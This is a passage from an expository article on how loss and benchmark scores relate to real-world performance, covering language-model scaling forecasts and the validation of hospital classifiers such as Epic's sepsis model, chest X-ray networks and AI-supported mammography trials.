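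A likely reason is that C4 contains very little code, so a model trained on it is worse at predicting code than its general ability would suggest. If a C4 model and a RedPajama model have the same loss on code, the C4 model has probably had more training or has more parameters, so it does better on questions in ordinary English. When loss is measured on C4 text instead, the C4 models have the advantage of having been trained on similar text, so a RedPajama model with the same loss is probably stronger.

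The models' scores are the same in both plots, so it would be a mistake to conclude from a higher score at equal loss that either collection is better training data. Comparing the models at equal computation would avoid this mistake.

The problem is smaller when all the training text comes from one source. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* extended limited data by either repeating documents or having another language model paraphrase them. The original documents and the validation text all came from one collection. Models of different sizes, up to 600 million parameters, fell on a single curve relating loss to average accuracy on five benchmarks. This is good evidence that loss can be used to compare ways of reusing the same documents, but it doesn't show that loss can be used to compare different collections.

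### Model ladders

One response to these problems is to measure loss on the benchmark itself. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) defined task loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of training data for each size. For each benchmark, they fitted a formula to predict task loss from model size and amount of training data, and an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from task loss.

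They then predicted the accuracy of two much larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The ladder took about 1% of the computation used to train these two.

| Benchmark | 7B, predicted | 7B, actual | 13B, predicted | 13B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
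| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% |

The predictions for the first four benchmarks are within about two points, which is very accurate for single benchmarks. For the other four, the average error is 6.9 points. The researchers had left out two more benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the ladder models didn't improve steadily on them.

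Errors from the two stages can add up or partly cancel. For the 7B model on ARC-Challenge, the first stage overestimated the task loss by 7%, and the second would have underestimated accuracy by 7.6% even with the true loss. Together they underestimated accuracy by 16.9%. On Social IQa, the first stage overestimated the loss by 4.3%, which lowers the predicted accuracy, but the second overestimated accuracy by 4.7%. The final prediction was only 2% off, partly by luck.

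The best loss for predicting scores depended on the benchmark. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the ordinary loss on C4 text, the relative error for the 7B model fell from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge but rose from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. A developer would have to know in advance which loss to use for each benchmark.

### Predicting accuracy directly from computation

If two stages add errors, leaving out the loss might help. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, fitted accuracy directly to the amount of computation:

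$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

*Q* is the accuracy, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The formula applies to models trained on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, in this case 20.

The formula has only two constants and gives an S-shaped curve, so accuracy rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as computation increases. Suppose α is 0.3 and a model has an accuracy of 13.5%, so that −ln *Q* is 2. With a tenth of the computation, its accuracy would be only about 2%. Ten times as much computation would halve −ln *Q* to 1, which is an accuracy of about 37%. Another factor of ten would raise accuracy to about 60%, and a third to about 78%.

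The researchers ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the formula on 12 benchmarks. They fitted it to the runs that used less compute and predicted the scores of those that used more. The predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, by 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The benchmarks included programming and mathematics, for which a model has to write an answer instead of choosing one, so there is no correct option on which to measure a task loss.

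Krajewski and colleagues conclude that the direct method extrapolates better than the two-stage one. Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite on half of their benchmarks when they merged their two stages into one formula. But that formula had seven constants fitted to only 16 models, so it was much easier to fit badly.

The small errors in the Apple experiments also come from shorter extrapolations. The test runs used at most 6.7 times the computation limit for the fitted runs, while the 13B model in the ladder experiment used about 200 times as much computation as the largest ladder model.

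A direct fit also works only while the training data stay the same. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture and text sources, but mixed the sources in different proportions. With equal computation, the two series differed in accuracy on benchmarks such as HellaSwag. A developer who changes the mixture therefore has to train a new set of small models for the fit. Loss on a given text can at least show whether the new mixture has made a model better or worse at predicting that text.

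### Using the losses on single tokens

Average loss on benchmark text is also an unreliable way to compare models trained on different data. Ge and colleagues measured it for a range of published models and found that models with the same average loss could have quite different accuracies on MMLU and on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems. Similarly, loss on general web text ranks dissimilar models poorly.

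Because an average counts a decisive token no more than a choice of wording, Ge and colleagues gave each token a weight for each benchmark. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of token *i*, a model's capability score is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where *n* is the number of characters in the text. With equal weights, this would be the ordinary loss per character. They trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen language model to choose the weights, so that an S-shaped curve in the capability score matched the accuracies of the smaller models in each of several series. They then predicted the accuracies of larger models in the same series. The typical miss (the square root of the average squared error) was about 4 points on MMLU and 8 on GSM8K. That is accurate enough to separate a weak model from a strong one, but not two similar ones.

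Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict a language model's later accuracies on a benchmark from its accuracies so far and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 tokens of text. They trained the network on 144 public training runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 training datasets. They tested it on other runs, giving it the accuracies from the first 20% of each.

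Over 66 benchmarks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to the average loss. The curves had an advantage because the researchers gave them the true later loss, which a developer would have to predict. The network also correctly predicted which of two training configurations was better 76.6% of the time, versus about 64% for the curves.

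The token probabilities may contribute less to this result than they appear to. The researchers also trained one network using only past accuracies and another using past accuracies and the average token probability. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Curve from average loss | Network, past accuracies only | Network, with average probability | Network, with every token's probability |
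|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing the model's earlier accuracies on the same benchmark. The separate token probabilities help further, but very little on MMLU. On eight of the ten benchmarks that Hu and colleagues list individually, adding the average probability made the forecasts worse than using no token probabilities. A developer who has already started a training run should therefore look at its benchmark scores so far before relying on a curve from loss to accuracy.

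### Why scores jump while the loss falls smoothly

Some benchmarks give credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a correct answer has *ℓ* tokens and the model's average loss on them is *L*, the probability that the model writes exactly that answer is e^(−*ℓL*). For an answer of ten tokens, lowering the loss from 1.0 to 0.5 nats raises this probability from 0.005% to 0.7%, a change too small to notice on most benchmarks. Lowering the loss by a similar amount again, from 0.5 to 0.1, raises the probability to 37%. This formula is a special case of the curve that Gadre and colleagues fit, with ε and *k* equal to 1 and γ equal to *ℓ*.

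The score on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct ending of a story a probability of 0.02 and the best wrong ending 0.01, so it answers correctly. After more training, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the correct ending has fallen from 3.9 to 3.2 nats, but the model now chooses the wrong one. This can easily happen because a model that learns to write more natural English will give a higher probability to every ending that sounds natural.

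Bhagia and colleagues tried to allow for this with a loss that includes all the answer options. It improved predictions for a few benchmarks, such as Social IQa. But the relative error on MMLU for the 7B model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%, because this loss was harder to extrapolate and small errors in it had a large effect on predicted accuracy.

Accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. An evaluator can compare the probabilities of the full answers, or list the options in the question and compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Bhagia and colleagues chose the first method because models can't reliably use the letters until they have several billion parameters. Accuracy on the same questions can therefore rise steadily with the first method but stay near chance with the second until the model is large enough.

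These effects are central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seem absent in small models and then appear in larger ones. Wei and colleagues described many such cases in 2022. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps could result from how the tasks were scored, and that a smoother measure could show steady progress in the same models. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some abilities appear only once the pretraining loss falls below a threshold.

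Researchers have not settled whether sudden jumps in benchmark scores come from the scoring or from a real change. Lourie and colleagues say that a different measure can sometimes remove emergence, but they cite work from 2025 in which other cases remained "stubbornly emergent". Krajewski and colleagues likewise accept that either can cause a jump. Scoring clearly explains the jump for the ten-token answer, where the probability of each token rises gradually, but that doesn't show that every jump has this cause.

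The cause of a jump in scores often matters little for forecasting. If all the small models score no better than guessing, their scores give almost no information about when a larger model will do better. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula without runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because those scores were too noisy. A smoother measure can show progress earlier, but the developer still has to know how it relates to the final score.

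### Noise between checkpoints

Even after a model has become good at a task, its score can rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and code. The largest model's scores fluctuated throughout training in all nine task categories except machine translation. Answers to many individual questions changed from right to wrong and back, even late in training.

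Larger models' scores were not consistently steadier than smaller models' scores, but the average over all categories was much steadier than the scores for most individual categories. In the last fifth of the 13B model's training, the standard deviation was 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions and 0.6 for the overall score. The steadiness of averages is another reason Gadre and colleagues could predict one so well.

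Averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise in benchmark scores. If the checkpoints are close together, the averaged model scores roughly the average of their scores, so random fluctuations partly cancel. Nishida and colleagues found that this made scores steadier in most categories and slightly better on average. It requires no extra training, but the developer has to keep the checkpoints.

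Developers might also be able to use noise in small models to identify forecasts that will be poor. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the error in predicting the 7B model's accuracy from its task loss. However, Winogrande had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.33, so this warning sign needs more testing.

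This noise is a problem when a developer compares two models with similar scores. On OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, the ladder model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point over those ten checkpoints. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the standard deviation was 0.1 points. A one-point lead at a single checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that one model is better on OpenBookQA, but the same lead on MMLU would be hard to explain by this noise.

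### Giving every model the same fine-tuning

Models also differ in how well their training has prepared them for a particular test. Suppose two models know the same facts, but only one saw many questions with lettered options during pretraining. That model scores 60%, while the other scores 45% because it often fails to connect its answer with the right letter. If both then scored 65% after brief training on similar questions, the original gap would have come from familiarity with the format.

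"Train-before-test" removes this difference by fine-tuning every model on the same training examples for a benchmark before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The benchmarks often ranked the models differently before the fine-tuning but agreed much more closely after it. The models' ranking by perplexity also moved closer to their ranking by benchmark score. Unequal preparation for the tests may therefore partly explain why loss is only weakly related to accuracy across dissimilar models.

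The method needs suitable training examples for every benchmark, and fine-tuning 61 models on 24 benchmarks takes 1,464 training runs. It measures how well a model performs after fine-tuning, which is useful to a developer who plans to fine-tune it. Someone who will use a published model as it is needs an ordinary test score, which reflects any points the model loses by handling the format incorrectly.

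## Classifiers in hospitals

Benchmarks and held-out data measure how well a classifier performs before anyone relies on it. Hospitals also record what happens to patients afterwards, so medicine is the best-documented field for checking whether good test results hold up in practice.

Medical researchers usually report a classifier's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and rarely its loss. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a poorly calibrated classifier can still have a high one.

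### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a logistic regression model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100, updated several times an hour. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

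Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to the labels. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but hospitals wanted it to find the cases that clinicians were missing. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct for its own definition of sepsis.

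### Alerts that come too late

An alert is of little use if the patient is already being treated. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the same model's measured performance depends on when its predictions are made relative to treatment. They used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and changed only which predictions they counted.

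| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model in the same hospital looks excellent in the first row, but in the last row a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than one picked at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a doctor's order for them could raise the score. The model also has less information early in a patient's stay, which makes early predictions harder.

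According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the hospital in the first Michigan study had set a low threshold for alerts, which produces more false alarms. But the threshold, a score of 6, was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

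Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside researchers had measured AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, the highest of which matched the top of Epic's own range.

### False alarms when the disease is rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if few patients have the disease. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients have it. A classifier flags 90% of the sick patients (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves out 90% of the healthy ones (its specificity). It flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 alerts are right. That is 8.3%, or 1 in 12. In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the disease,

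$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}.$$

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff spend two hours for every case they find. They may also start to ignore the alerts. The error rate is a poor guide here, because this classifier is right for 90% of patients, while one that never raises an alert is right for 99%.

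Flagging every sick patient would hardly help, because only 1 alert in 11 would be correct. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would make almost half of the alerts correct.

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022, which uses decision trees and which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The first version did worse at all four. On predictions made before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so late alerts no longer explain most of its performance.

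The table shows the results when each health system's threshold is set to flag 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

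MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Staff who responded to every score above the threshold would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold that flagged 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

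These AUCs may be slightly too high, because staff could see the alerts. The study's definition of sepsis includes orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. The number of recorded sepsis cases didn't change noticeably after the model's introduction, which suggests the effect was small. The AUCs also leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better.

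### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

The labels caused much of the trouble with Epic's first model, but chest X-ray classifiers can fail because of the images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They used 158,323 images in total.

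A network trained on images from two hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The researchers stopped training when the validation loss no longer improved, but they measured that loss only on images from the training hospitals.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital could serve as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. A separate network recognised the hospital in more than 99.9% of images from these two sources, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. Within each hospital, where this shortcut is useless, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

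To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, measured performance rose and performance elsewhere fell. This is strong evidence for the cause, but the figures in the last column are imprecise because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

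Training a classifier for a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers on its wards and in its emergency department, and a network could tell every time which of the two an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a classifier could use the X-ray's origin to help predict it. COVID-19 classifiers had similar trouble. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

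### Faster reports and the same wait

Those were research networks, but some British hospitals now use commercial chest X-ray classifiers. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of one of them, qXR, with 93,326 X-rays at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue for reporting. On the other days it didn't, but the staff writing the reports could still see its findings.

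| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a diagnosis of lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |

The reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients did not get their scans or diagnoses significantly sooner, probably because hospitals had too little capacity to act on the reports quickly. In an earlier and much smaller study, some of the same researchers arranged for staff to read X-rays immediately and send patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. Tests on stored images could not have shown the effect of hospital capacity, because the images contain no information about the wait for a scanner.

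Lung cancer was also rare, with 558 diagnoses, or 0.6% of the X-rays. The software and the written report disagreed about at least one finding in 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 81% of them. Staff had the software's findings on all days, and the researchers compared only ways of ordering the queue, so the trial doesn't show that the software is useless.

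### Treatment that changes the outcome

Doctors use predictions to choose treatments, and those treatments change patients' outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can therefore harm patients and still have a good AUC after hospitals start using it.

In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with late-stage cancer, then decides to limit it to patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

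In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without treatment. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive that long with treatment and 30 without. The new policy withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, so 20 more of them die within six months. The model's predictions look better because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

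A useful alert can look inaccurate when it leads to effective treatment. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without early treatment, 40 of those 100 would develop sepsis, as would 45 of the other 900. If early treatment reduces the cases among flagged patients from 40 to 10, then 90 of the alerts look like false alarms, including 30 for patients whose sepsis was prevented.

| Use of the model | AUC before | AUC after | Harm before | Harm after |
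|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding radiotherapy | 0.66 | 0.75 | 70 of 200 die | 90 of 200 die |
| Early treatment for sepsis | 0.70 | 0.54 | 85 of 1,000 develop sepsis | 55 of 1,000 develop sepsis |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful model and withdraw the helpful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because using it changed no outcomes. Their proofs cover a simple case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

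Such a policy can also make its own mistakes hard to detect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show the improvement, because no patient below the cutoff would have received the treatment.

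### Trials in which classifiers helped

Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing what happens to patients with and without the classifier. The Swedish trial MASAI did this for breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a classifier assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), screening with the classifier detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures imply that about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer and that roughly 3 in 10 positive results were correct. That share is much larger than in the earlier example with 1% prevalence, mainly because the specificity is much higher.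 Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the classifier and 1.76 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether the rate was at most 20% higher with the classifier, and it showed that it was. The classifier therefore saved work without making screening worse. The claim of fewer aggressive cancers is less certain because the researchers did not test those numbers statistically. The trial also doesn't show whether using the classifier will reduce deaths.

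A trial of the warning system CONCERN measured deaths across about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units, only some of which used the system. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital death rates of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

CONCERN calculates its scores from nurses' records, including how often they check on a patient. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that nurses watch a patient more closely when they notice small changes, and that the score makes their concern visible to the rest of the team. Epic's first model also picked up signs that clinicians were worried, but often after they had started treatment. The same kind of input can be useless or valuable, depending on whether the people who receive the alert already have the information it conveys.

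The evidence for sepsis alerts is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, found two randomised studies in which alerts led to faster antibiotics. In one, with 598 patients, the median wait fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours when the alert also went to a pharmacist, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. The reported reductions in deaths come from non-randomised studies. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) found that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced a model, but other changes over the same period could have contributed.

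### Which systems researchers check

Nobody can calculate from these studies what share of hospital classifiers work. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, and most of those hospitals publish nothing. Published failures may be unrepresentative, because a hospital overwhelmed by false alarms has more reason to investigate than one whose system causes no complaints, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than an ordinary success. Developers have more reason to publish successes, so those may be unrepresentative too.

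The hospitals that publish tend to be large academic centres. In the study of Epic's second version, the two health systems represented only by such centres had the lowest AUCs, probably because their patients have more complicated illnesses and more often develop sepsis after admission. Results from these centres could therefore make a model look worse than it is in an ordinary hospital.

External evaluations also take a long time to appear. The first large multicentre study of Epic's second version appeared in 2026, about four years after that version's release, and by then 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan researchers published their results.
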